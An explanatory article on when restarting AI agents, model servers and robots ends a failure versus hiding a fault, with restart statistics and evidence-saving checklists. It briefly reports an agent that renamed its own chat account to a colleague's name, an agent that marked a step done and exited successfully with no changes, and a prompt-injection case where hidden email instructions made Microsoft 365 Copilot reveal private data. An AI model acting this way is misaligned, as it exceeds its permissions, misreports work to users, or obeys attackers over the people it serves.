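# When restarting an AI system fixes a failure and when it hides the fault

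## What a restart clears and what it leaves

Restarting a computer system means discarding its working state and starting again from a known one. This is often the fastest way to get a broken system working again, and nobody has to understand the failure first. People restart AI systems, such as coding assistants, model servers and robots, for the same reason. But the discarded state may hold the only evidence of a defect that will cause another failure.

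The early 2026 support thread *Agent Gets Stuck on "Thinking"* is a fairly typical case. It concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands for the user. A user reported that the agent had hung mid-session and then, when prompted again, produced the same few junk symbols until it timed out. Neither restarting the editor nor restarting the PC helped. Cursor's staff suggested a new chat, because the old session was "probably already in a bad state". Another user with the same trouble found that new chats did help, though the junk sometimes came back after a couple of exchanges. Staff suspected the feature that picks a model automatically, until users who had picked a model by hand reported the same problem. The thread ends with staff saying that the issue should be resolved, without giving a cause.

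Opening a new chat helped and rebooting the PC did not, although a reboot looks like a much bigger step. The reboot left the saved conversation in place, and at least part of the trouble was apparently in that conversation.

### Faults, triggers and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for the terms engineers use to describe computer failures. A *fault* is a defect in code, data, hardware, model or configuration that can cause a failure. It may lie dormant for years until a *trigger*, which is an input or condition, activates it. The active fault then makes part of the system's *state* wrong. State is everything the system holds at a given moment that affects what it does next. A *failure* occurs when the system visibly does the wrong thing or stops. Suppose a billing program mishandles leap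 years. The defective line of code is the fault, 29 February is the trigger, the wrong due date in memory is the wrong state, and the failure occurs when a customer gets the invoice. Much wrong state never causes a failure, because the program overwrites it before using it.

A restart discards the wrong state, which is the middle of this chain. It removes the fault only if the fault is part of that state. Otherwise, the system can fail again when the trigger recurs.

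Recovery methods differ in how much state they keep. A *retry* repeats the failed operation with the working state intact. A *clean restart* discards the working state and starts from a known initial one. A *rollback* returns to an earlier saved state, such as a checkpoint from ten minutes before the failure, so it keeps anything that was already wrong at that point.

Retrying can leave an AI agent's original error in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and trace each failure to its origin. In 34 of the runs, the system responded to the trouble, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same loop returned in a different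 form.

### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs, Mandelbugs and ageing

Engineers sort faults by how reliably they cause a failure. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) called such bugs solid and easily detected. His *Heisenbug* goes away when someone looks at it, and he conjectured that most faults left in production software are of this soft kind. Bruce Lindsay, who coined the word, used it more narrowly for a fault whose behaviour changes because someone is probing it. For example, a debugging tool might slow a program down just enough to avoid a collision.

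*Mandelbug*, named after the fractal mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is the broader term. It covers faults whose failures look random because the path to them is complicated. The failure may come long after its trigger, so repeating the last few steps doesn't reproduce it. The trigger may also involve the operating system, other programs or the hardware. The standard example is a race condition, where a program fails only if two of its threads run in an order the programmer did not foresee.

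A simpler division is often enough for deciding whether to restart. A *transient fault* causes a failure under a passing condition, such as unlucky timing, that is unlikely to be present on the next attempt. A *systematic fault* remains after a restart and causes a failure whenever its trigger returns. "Transient" describes the trigger, because the defective code behind a race condition also remains after a restart.

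*Software ageing* is degradation that builds up with running time. Avižienis and colleagues list memory leaks, threads that never end, unreleased file locks, fragmented storage and accumulated rounding errors. A famous example is the Patriot missile battery whose timing error grew with every hour since its last reboot. By convention, ageing faults count as Mandelbugs because running time is part of the system's internal environment. That classification can mislead, since an ageing fault may be entirely deterministic. A server that leaks 50 megabytes of memory an hour and has 12 gigabytes to spare will fail after 240 hours. Each restart gives it exactly ten more days, so an operator who checks only whether restarts succeed will not notice the leak.

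Real failures can occur after a nearly fixed period of uptime. Feedbagel's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Issue*, a summary of a bug report, describes servers with Nvidia's B200 chips on which the command for checking the chips hangs after about 66 days and 12 hours of continuous running. The resulting job failures look random to someone who encounters them once, but anyone who compares the uptime of several machines can see that they depend on how long each machine has been running. A restart gets the machine working again, but the command will presumably hang after another 66 days.

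### Ending the failure and removing the fault

"Did the restart fix it?" covers two separate questions, whether the failure ended and whether the fault is gone. All four combinations of answers occur.

A restart clears the failure and removes the fault when the fault is in the state being discarded. For example, stray radiation can flip a bit in the copy of a model's weights (its learned parameters) held in a chip's memory. Reloading the weights from disk permanently removes the error. Such a fault may not be obvious while it lasts. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Aiden Rubey and colleagues injected random two-bit faults into model weights across 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and finished at higher cost, but a few faults led to meaningful errors in otherwise normal behaviour.

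A restart is more awkward when it ends the failure but leaves the fault, as with the leak. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a subtler example in the company's coding agent. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it on every later turn for as long as that process ran, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. This description implies that a new process would have behaved normally until its first long pause. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff, and fixed the code on April 10.

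Sometimes a restart neither fixes a failure nor hides the fault. On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. Combined with other prompt changes, the limit hurt coding quality, with one evaluation showing a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Starting a new session would not have helped users, because every new session began with the same instructions. This kind of restart is the least useful, but it is also the least misleading because the failure remains visible.

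In the remaining case, a restart removes the fault but the failure continues. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. Logged into the office chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. A clean restart would clear the agent's mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep the wrong name. Strictly speaking, the misnamed account is then a fault in its own right for the new agent, because one component's failure becomes the next one's fault, as Avižienis and colleagues describe.

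Wiping the history may make matters worse if it hides damage that is still there. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where one had saved a wrong value, and let another model take over. When they edited the history to show the right value being saved but left the wrong one in place, the second model got 44% of the remaining targets right, compared with 50% with the original history. They tested a falsified history, not an empty one, so the result does not directly apply to clean restarts, but these carry the same kind of danger.

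It is harder to say how common each combination is in practice. Wang and colleagues' annotator read the transcripts of their 95 failed runs and judged whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault entered would have been enough. The annotator judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault had spread to state shared with other agents. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or third-party system, so the sample is of almost no use for assessing cases like the renamed account.

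After a restart, an operator can usually see whether the system works again, but not whether the fault is still there. In *Error: NMI watchdog: BUG: soft lockup*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a server's owner reports that the machine slowed down and ignored a reboot command. The owner cut the power, the machine came back and ran normally, and the owner asks why it happened. Either a one-off hardware upset or a driver bug that will cause the failure again would explain everything in that account.

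### What each layer keeps

"Restarting the agent" is ambiguous because an agent has several layers and most resets reach only some of them. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. The text it can read at one time is its *context window*, which serves as the agent's working memory and holds the task, the conversation, the plan and the results so far. A *harness* is an ordinary program that calls the model, runs the tools specified in its output and feeds back the results, in a loop. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state, counts files, running processes and external network services as the agent's environment. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026), which sorted 385 real faults in agent systems into 34 types, lists state that lasts through many rounds of the harness's loop among the features that set agents apart from traditional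 software.

| Layer | What it holds | What resets it | What survives that reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Conversation, plan, tool results | A new conversation | Every other layer in this table |
| Stored memory | Notes, instruction files and task lists for later sessions | Deleting or restoring the files | Anything an open conversation has already read from them |
| Harness process | Flags, timers, open connections | Ending the process and starting a new one | Saved conversations, settings, bugs in the harness code |
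| Sandbox (the agent's isolated workspace) | Files, installed software, running processes | Removing it and building a new one from its image | Defects in the image; files in storage outside it |
| Model server | Queued requests, cached computations | Restarting the server program | Server code and settings; conversations that the harness will send again |
| Model weights | Learned behaviour | Reloading, for a damaged copy in memory; otherwise a different version of the model | After reloading, everything the model learned in training |
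| Hardware | Chip memory, the state of firmware and drivers | A device reset, a reboot or a full power cycle, depending on the failure | Defective parts; bugs in firmware and drivers |
| Outside world | Sent messages, payments, database entries, renamed accounts | No restart; someone has to reverse or correct each effect | Everything |

The kind of reset that works suggests where the bad state is. Restarting the program didn't fix the Cursor user's problem, but starting a new chat fixed it for a while for at least one other person who had it. *Re-starting Antigravity almost 30 times in a day* (2026), a thread about another coding agent, describes the opposite pattern. A new chat window got stuck while loading, and the user had to kill the whole program to get any work done. This suggests the fault was in the program's own process, or something it connects to, rather than in the conversation.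 Another participant recommended having each new window read the project's instruction and task files, which is a sensible way to carry work across but also carries over any mistakes in those files.

Even within one layer, some restarts clear more than others. *Xid 62 / Xid 154 GSP PMU halt crash*, a user's report about a workstation graphics card, describes firmware that crashed repeatedly under sustained load. An ordinary reboot did not revive the card, so the user had to cut the power. The crashes continued after the user installed a newer driver meant to fix them.

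Running processes in a sandbox are harder to save than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that tools which save only files discard the memory of every running process. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that tears down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them later, therefore does so only when these conditions hold: the conversation and task progress are stored outside the sandbox, each action runs to completion in a fresh process, and every file that later actions need is in a designated directory. If a task depends on a background server, the system leaves the sandbox running.

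Designers can choose which parts of a system fail together. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older design that kept the agent and its code in one container, so the run was lost whenever the container failed. The newer design separates the harness from the sandbox and records every model call, tool call and result in a separate log, which the harness can use to reconstruct the run. This protects the work, but because the log is complete, it also restores the turn where the run went wrong.

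Trouble starts when only some of the layers that depend on one another survive a restart. In *my ai agent didnt do anything*, a developer describes resuming a failed task. The to-do list had survived, almost complete, but the code from the earlier run was lost because the agent had never committed it to the project's version history. The resumed agent put off step 7, for reasons the developer still could not fully determine, ticked off step 8 and exited successfully, even though the branch contained no changes.

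## How often a restart ends the failure

Someone deciding whether to restart usually knows little about the fault, so they have to rely on what happened to other systems. The two classic field results differ widely. In one computer maker's print software, a second attempt worked in 131 of 132 cases. Fifteen years later, two researchers studied the serious bugs in three popular open-source programs and judged that automatic recovery would work for only 5–14% of them.

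### Two field results

Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which built machines meant to keep running when a part failed. He studied 132 faults recorded in the error logs of several dozen systems, all in the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. The spooler's processes checked their own data and stopped as soon as they found anything wrong. When one stopped, a partner took over and retried the operation. Gray called the fault a Bohrbug if the partner failed too and a Heisenbug if it didn't. Only one of the 132 faults was a Bohrbug.

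Gray's explanation was that testing and years of use remove the bugs that cause a failure on every attempt. The remaining bugs need rare conditions, such as a brief device fault or two operations colliding, and a second attempt runs under slightly different conditions. He acknowledged that he had little evidence. A poll had given him no numbers, and the spooler count was his only experiment.

Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system, in which about 90% of the software faults in system software had recovery routines. These routines kept the system running in 76% of cases. Gray estimated that this quadrupled the time between software failures, because only about one fault in four still brought the system down. If every fault without a routine caused a failure, the overall success rate was about 68% and the time between failures roughly tripled. A recovery routine can also make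 repairs that a plain restart can't, so the 76% is only a rough guide to how often a restart would work.

In 2000, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested Gray's conjecture on the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. They picked out 139 distinct bugs from thousands of bug reports and mailing-list messages. Each bug made a released version crash, hang, return an error or become insecure. For each one, they asked whether the failure depended on a condition outside the program and, if so, whether that condition would probably have passed by the next attempt.

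| Program | Fails whatever the conditions | Needs a condition that lasts | Needs a condition that passes | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 36 | 7 | 7 | 14% |
| GNOME | 39 | 3 | 3 | 7% |
| MySQL | 38 | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| All three | 113 | 14 | 12 | 9% |

Apache crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address, and MySQL crashed when someone counted the rows of an empty table. Retrying doesn't help with bugs like these. A full disk is a typical lasting condition, since most systems don't free up space on their own. The last group, bugs triggered by passing conditions, includes race conditions and slow replies from a name server. The researchers reasoned from the bug reports and didn't test a recovery system on the bugs. They acknowledged that the line between lasting and passing conditions was partly subjective, though this doesn't affect the 113 bugs in the first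 group.

### Why the results differ

Gray counted failures in logs, while the Michigan researchers counted each bug once, however often it caused a failure. Suppose a program has nine deterministic bugs, each triggered by an obscure input that comes up once a year, and one race condition that causes a failure every week. Nine of its ten bugs are deterministic, but 52 of its 61 failures in a year are transient. An operator facing a failure needs to know what share of failures are transient, so counting failures, as Gray did, is more relevant. The Michigan researchers also pointed out that bug reports may understate transient faults, because people tend not to report what they can't reproduce.

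Gray judged success generously, however, counting any successful takeover as a sign of a soft fault. In *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, Lee and Iyer (1995) looked more closely at why takeovers succeed, using 200 reports from 1991 of processor failures that seemed to come from Tandem's operating system. Of the 169 software failures they could score, 138 (82%) stopped only one processor, and the rest of the system kept running.

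The backup ran the same task again without hitting the fault in only 40 of those 138 cases. In another 28, nothing reran the task. For example, an operator ran a monitoring command with a rarely used option, which corrupted the processor's memory. The backups on other processors were unaffected because the command had never run there. In 22 cases, the processor that stopped had been running a backup, so the main process was unaffected. Analysts could not find the cause of 26 more, and Lee and Iyer suspected that many of these were errors detected only after the task had finished.

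The analysts also found 17 failures in which the backup stopped because of the same fault as the original. Together with the 40 successful reruns, these give a success rate of about 70% in cases where the same work probably ran twice. The figure is rough because it leaves out every case the analysts could not explain. It may still be the best single estimate of how often a retry succeeds on well-tested software, and it is well below Gray's 99%.

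The treatment of state explains some of the remaining gap. The Michigan researchers assumed a recovery system that has no information about the application and therefore has to preserve all its state, including any memory leak. A clean restart would probably clear two of Apache's seven "lasting" conditions, a resource leak and a shortage of file descriptors (the handles a program uses for its open files). It would probably also clear, for a while, one of the 36 bugs in the first column, a leak that took Apache's shared memory past 100 megabytes in under five hours. Counting these three as fixed by a restart raises Apache's share from 14% to 20%. The increase is small because most of the bugs had nothing to do with accumulated state.

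The remaining explanation, Gray's own, is the age of the software. New products do fail repeatedly. About a third of the 166 system failures reported to Tandem over seven months were recurring problems in new hardware or software. But if use gradually removes Bohrbugs, their share should fall as a product matures, and it generally doesn't. In Apache and MySQL it stayed about the same from release to release. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, Chillarege (2011) found that the share of Mandelbugs in one commercial product seemed to drop with age. A likely reason is that developers keep adding features, and new Bohrbugs with them, so the code that fails may be quite new even when the product is old.

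### Later counts of Mandelbugs

Since then, researchers have sorted the faults in many other programs into Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified 520 faults in the onboard software of 18 NASA missions. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, give the totals and remark on how many are Bohrbugs. Chillarege similarly estimated that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20–40% of the faults in his product.

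*An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Du, Sui and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,555 bug reports on TensorFlow, MXNet and PaddlePaddle, which are libraries for building and training neural networks. About 1,550 of the reports described actual bugs. The table compares the results with the NASA figures and the earlier studies the paper cites. Rows total less than 100% where some faults could not be classified.

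| Software | Bohrbugs | Mandelbugs |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 55.8% | 36.3% |
| MySQL | 56.6% | 38.0% |
| NASA onboard software | 61.4% | 36.5% |
| Android | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| MXNet | 69.1% | 29.2% |
| PaddlePaddle | 73.1% | 22.6% |
| TensorFlow | 78.2% | 16.4% |

The deep learning libraries have the highest shares of Bohrbugs. Du and colleagues attribute this to the rapid addition of features and the difficulty of testing software without knowing exactly what the correct output is. The Bohrbug share in MXNet and PaddlePaddle rose over the study period. In TensorFlow it fell at first, around the time the library began to support several machines and platforms, and then rose slowly.

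A bug counts as a Mandelbug if its trigger is complicated, whether or not a restart fixes it, so these percentages are not restart success rates. One of the MXNet examples is a crash that occurs when a program loads a certain kind of older model more than twice. It counts as a Mandelbug because of the delay between cause and failure, but a restarted program that loads the model three times will crash again. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the 38% of MySQL bugs classed as Mandelbugs here and the 5% of bugs classed as transient in the Michigan count.

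The data are also biased in the opposite direction. Du and colleagues excluded 10–14% of the reports as invalid, some of them because developers could not reproduce the failure, and some of those failures were surely genuine transient faults.

### Incidents in AI cloud services

Studies of AI services in production show more directly what operators do, though most come from one company. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers, and recorded the first action that worked in each.

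| What ended the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No action, or monitoring only | 75 | 48% |
| Urgent change to code or configuration | 44 | 28% |
| More capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restart | 14 | 9% |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% |

A restart ended 9% of the incidents. This figure does not measure how often restarts work, because it leaves out the engineers' failed restarts. The figure for no action is more useful for judging a restart afterwards, because it shows that nearly half of these serious incidents ended on their own. If an engineer had restarted a server during one of those 75 incidents, the restart would have appeared to fix it.

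*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft over nearly four years, up to February 2024. Restarting or rebuilding a component ended only 3.1% of the severe incidents, while 19.7% ended without intervention. Engineers ended 15.2% by rolling back code or configuration, and 22.4% with improvised measures, such as blocking one abusive user.

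Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Even if every code change fixed a code bug, engineers ended nearly two thirds of the code-bug incidents in some other way. In many of those, the bug probably remained at least until someone wrote a proper fix, though going back to an earlier version may have removed newly introduced bugs in others.

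Both sets of figures cover only severe incidents, and most of the failures that restarts end may be minor. Chen and colleagues note that Microsoft's automated tools deal with some problems before customers notice. A server that crashes at night and restarts itself within a minute will rarely cause a high-severity incident.

People who run open-source models on their own machines face a different mix of faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by such users, traces 52.9% of crashes to the environment and infrastructure around the model. Half of the 16 slowdowns came from missing or incompatible software, which a restart does not fix. A restart may help more with the 19 hangs. Eight of them came from problems coordinating work across several chips, although a wrong setting, which would survive a restart, can also cause that kind of hang.

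### What a failed restart tells the operator

A restart that fails is evidence about the fault. Let *s* be the chance, before any restart, that the fault is systematic and will cause the failure every time. Let *q* be the chance that one restart gets past the failure if the fault is transient. A systematic fault survives *k* restarts with certainty. A transient one causes *k* failures in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fault is systematic after *k* failed restarts is

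*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)^*k*)

Each failed restart multiplies the odds of a systematic fault by 1/(1 − *q*), which is ten when *q* is 0.9. The starting odds from Gray's logs are 1 to 131, so after one failed restart they are 10 to 131, a probability of about 7%. The next table uses *q* = 0.9. Its Apache row counts lasting conditions as systematic because a retry doesn't clear them either.

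| Source of the starting estimate | Before any restart | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's spooler logs | 0.8% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| Lee and Iyer's reruns (17 of 57 failed again) | 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| NASA onboard software | 61% | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Apache bug reports | 86% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A second or even a third restart is reasonable under Gray's starting estimate, but under Apache's, if one restart fails, restarting almost certainly won't fix the problem and further attempts mostly waste time. Limits on automatic restarts are based on the same reasoning.

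The choice of *q* matters as much as the choice of *s*, and 0.9 fits Gray's data poorly. If one retry in ten had failed on transient faults, he would have seen about 13 repeat failures from those alone, but he saw only one in total. A *q* of about 0.99 or higher fits his logs better. At 0.99, a single failed restart raises the chance of a systematic fault from under 1% to 43%, and a second raises it to 99%. If a restart clears a transient fault only half the time, perhaps because the service is still overloaded when it comes back, three failures in a row raise that chance from under 1% to only 6%.

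The starting estimate should come from the study whose failures most resemble the case at hand. Gray's figure suits an operation that has worked thousands of times on software nobody has changed lately. A figure near Apache's suits a failure that began with a new release or follows one particular input. For AI agents, a reasonable starting estimate is that restoring the agent's own state won't be enough in about 63% of failures, based on 60 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced to their origins. A match with a known bug is a better guide than any of these averages. Lee and Iyer classed 110 of the 153 Tandem reports for which analysts found a software cause as repeats of a previously reported fault. An operator may therefore learn more by searching for the error message than by restarting again.

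The formula also assumes that restarts are independent, so each has the same chance of clearing a transient fault whatever happened before. This is often false. If a name server is down for ten minutes, three restarts in the first two minutes all run into the same outage and together provide little more evidence than one. In the worst case, Gray's estimate stays at 7% however many times the operator restarts the system. Waiting between attempts or moving to another machine makes the attempts more independent. A coding agent's repeated attempts have a similar problem, because the same model working from the same instructions may well make the same mistake.

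Nor does a successful restart prove that the fault was transient. In the formula a systematic fault always causes another failure, so one success would rule it out. In practice the trigger may simply be missing after the restart, like the monitoring command that nobody ran again on the Tandem backups. Let *r* be the chance that the trigger is missing. After one successful restart, the chance that the fault is systematic is

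*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

With Apache's *s* of 0.86, a *q* of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.5 (the trigger is missing half the time), the fault still has a 77% chance of being systematic after a restart gets the service running again. If the operator deliberately repeats the request that failed, cutting *r* to 0.1, a success lowers that chance to 41%.

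## What to save before restarting

Operators of large computers have long copied the system's state before restarting it, so they can look for the fault afterwards. Gray gives the timeline of a typical outage in 1985, in which a software fault or an operator's mistake brings down a large system.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The problem occurs |
| 3 | The operator decides to copy the state and restart |
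| 8 | The copy is complete |
| 12 | The operating system is running again |
| 17 | The database is running again |
| 70 | The terminal network is running again |
| 90 | Users have picked up their work |

The copy, which engineers call a *dump*, takes 5 of the 90 minutes. Gray reports that well-managed conventional systems of the time failed about once every two weeks. At that rate, skipping the dump would raise availability from 99.56% to 99.58%.

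Dumps can also make up for the time they take by helping engineers prevent later outages. Suppose a dump takes *d* minutes and the rest of the outage takes *r*. Total downtime stays the same if engineers use the dumps to prevent a fraction *d* / (*d* + *r*) of the failures. With Gray's figures this is 5/90, so dumps reduce total downtime if engineers use them to prevent more than one failure in 18. But if a server restarts in one minute and a dump takes five, they have to prevent more than five failures in six. The formula counts only downtime, so it understates the value of preventing a failure that corrupts files or injures someone.

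The faster a system restarts, the harder it is to justify delaying the restart to save a dump. Operators can avoid most of that delay by recording evidence before a failure, or by leaving one broken copy of the system untouched while other copies take over its work.

### The most short-lived evidence first

The standard advice on what to copy first comes from computer security. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), written for administrators whose systems have been broken into, recommends collecting the most volatile evidence first. Its example order is the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the tables of running processes and network connections, then temporary files, disks, logs on other machines, and finally backups. It also advises against shutting anything down before the collection is complete, and against stopping to analyse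 the evidence along the way. If an operator has ten minutes before a restart, reading a log file for eight of them leaves little time to copy more volatile evidence, and the log would probably have survived the restart.

For an LLM agent, a reasonable order is to save the model's unfinished output and the harness's memory first, then any part of the conversation the harness has not yet written to disk, then the processes running in the sandbox. Files in the sandbox can wait a little longer, and logs on other servers can wait until service is back.

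Collecting evidence can also change it. Brezinski and Killalea warn against tools that update the access time of every file they touch. Asking an agent what went wrong is a similar mistake, because the question and answer become part of its context. If the context was nearly full, they may trigger an automatic summary that removes the turns an investigator needs. It is safer to copy the conversation and question the copy. Even then, the answer is weak evidence, because the model produces it from the same context that led to the failure. Brezinski and Killalea similarly advise investigators not to trust the programs on a compromised machine.

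They recommend noting how far each machine's clock is from standard time, so that someone can later line up a robot's log with a server's. They also recommend writing down who was present and what each person did. They want the procedure automated where possible and tested in advance, because people make mistakes in a crisis. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, also gives exercises and tests a high priority, and notes that logs preserve information vital to detection, response and recovery. According to the podcast Framework, a related item in NIST's cybersecurity framework covers collecting incident data with its source and timestamps, and protecting all of these from alteration.

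Much of this advice is meant to produce evidence that a court will accept, and an ordinary crash rarely calls for signed notes or a chain of custody. Keeping one untouched copy of the evidence and working on a second is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and operators can't always tell an ordinary fault from an attack. An agent that suddenly does something strange may have a confused context, or it may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

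### Leaving one broken copy running

Many services run as several identical copies, and a program called a load balancer divides requests among them. If the copies start to fail, the operator can restart all but one and take the last one out of service for study. This restores service about as quickly as restarting every copy, with slightly less capacity. The broken copy keeps everything in its memory, including data that nobody thought to include in the dump script.

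The operator should choose a copy that clearly shows the failure and stop sending it new requests. The software that manages the copies will usually replace one that stops responding, so the operator has to turn off automatic restarts for the chosen copy. The operator must also block it from changing anything outside itself. This matters most for an agent, which might otherwise keep sending messages or editing shared files while people study it.

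Brezinski and Killalea recommend cutting off outside sources of change too, but they warn that some attackers' programs wipe the evidence when they lose their network connection. Ordinary software can also destroy evidence by accident when it is disconnected. It may close its stuck connections, or write so many error messages that they push older entries out of the log. Saving a quick dump before disconnecting the copy guards against both.

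Cutting off traffic to a copy changes its condition somewhat. If overload caused a hang, the copy may recover as soon as the requests stop, which is useful to know. The operator can also compare the isolated copy with the restarted ones. If the isolated copy recovers by itself, the restart may not be why the others recovered.

This approach needs spare machines, and a server full of AI chips is expensive to leave idle, so the operator should set a time limit. A robot usually has no spare copy. An agent is easier to preserve because its conversation is text and its workspace is mostly files. The operator can copy both exactly, then restart the original.

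### What to save from an agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a list of the information that investigators need and matches each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. It divides the causes of an incident into *system factors*, such as training or the harness code; *contextual factors*, such as an unclear task or a broken tool; and *cognitive errors*, such as overlooking a relevant file. The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and basic log data such as timestamps help identify all three. User prompts and web content help mainly with contextual factors, and logs from the harness components help mainly with system factors.

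The following checklist draws largely on theirs.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, the harness and its standing instructions | A change to any of them can cause a failure, and nobody can rebuild the run without them |
| The full context, before any summarising | A summary may leave out the turn where the error entered |
| Every tool call, with its raw result | Separates a mistake by the model from bad data supplied by a tool |
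| Inputs and outputs of filters, parsers and other parts of the harness | One of them may have dropped or changed something on the way |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the random seed | Another run under different settings may behave differently for that reason alone |
| Stored memory | The next session may act on it or overwrite it |
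| File changes, including uncommitted ones | Removing the sandbox deletes them |
| State of outside services before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket | The conversation may not show it |
| Reason for the restart, its time, and who or what ordered it | Without this, nobody can later tell a crash from routine maintenance |

Raw tool results are worth the space because a failure often appears in a different place from its cause. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund request that passes through several agents. One agent checks the refund policy and puts its explanation in a field called "reason". The next agent needs a field called "refund reason code", so the refund service rejects its request. The error appears in the second agent's log, but the cause is in the first agent's output, about a third of a second earlier, so restarting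 the second agent would not fix the failure.

Some failures produce no error message. In another example, a scheduling agent should keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but it cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call succeeds, so a log that records only whether calls succeeded shows no problem. An investigator needs the order of the calls and the original instruction to see the mistake.

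The record should also show both what a tool returned and what the harness passed on to the model, because the two can differ. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages in the terminal. Someone reading the complete terminal output would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the missing messages. Ezell and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a request limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders. A restart might well appear to fix this second failure if the limit has reset by then.

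Wang, Pei and colleagues tested whether a fault can be located from a detailed record. They ran an agent on 32 short tasks three times each and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. The record contained the agent's messages, tool calls, results and errors, along with snapshots of the system's state. A language model used it to identify the exact step where the fault entered in all 72 runs. This is evidence that a full record can be enough to locate a fault, though real failures are messier than planted ones. It doesn't show that every item in the record is necessary, because the researchers ran no comparison with a thinner one. Nor does it show whether engineers could reproduce the failure from the record.

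A model's written reasoning is worth saving because it may contain a false assumption that explains the failure, although Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway. These failures would call for different fixes, and the model's reasoning might help show which one occurred.

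### Model servers and robots

A model server's evidence is much larger than an agent's and disappears faster. A robot often restarts before anyone can collect anything.

| System | What to save | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Process memory, and the point each thread has reached | Shows where a hung program is stuck and what it is waiting for |
| Model server | Chip memory, or at least a checksum of the weights | Reloading the model erases any corruption |
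| Model server | Request mix: requests in progress and those just before | The trigger may be one unusual request, or several that the server processed together |
| Model server | Uptime and the history of memory use | Reveals ageing, especially when compared across machines |
| Model server | Recent driver and operating-system messages | A reboot clears any that exist only in memory |
| Robot | Rolling buffer of sensor data and commands | Shows what the software had to go on in the seconds before the failure |
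| Robot | Reset cause | Distinguishes a power cut from a software hang or a deliberate restart |
| Robot | Last task running | Narrows the search to one part of the program |

Uptime is probably the easiest useful item to save. It takes one command to record, and it would expose a fault like the hang on Nvidia's B200 servers after about 66 days of running. Chip memory takes much longer. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes to save at two gigabytes a second. If time is short, a good substitute for the weights is a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The operator can compare it with the checksum from a healthy server running the same model. A mismatch points to corruption but can't show which values changed.

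Robots commonly have a *watchdog*, a timer that resets the computer if the software stops signaling that it is running. This reset happens without waiting for a dump, so the robot has to record evidence continuously. A rolling buffer does this by keeping, say, the last 60 seconds of data and overwriting anything older. After a reset, the robot should save that buffer before starting a new one, or new data will overwrite the record of the failure within a minute.

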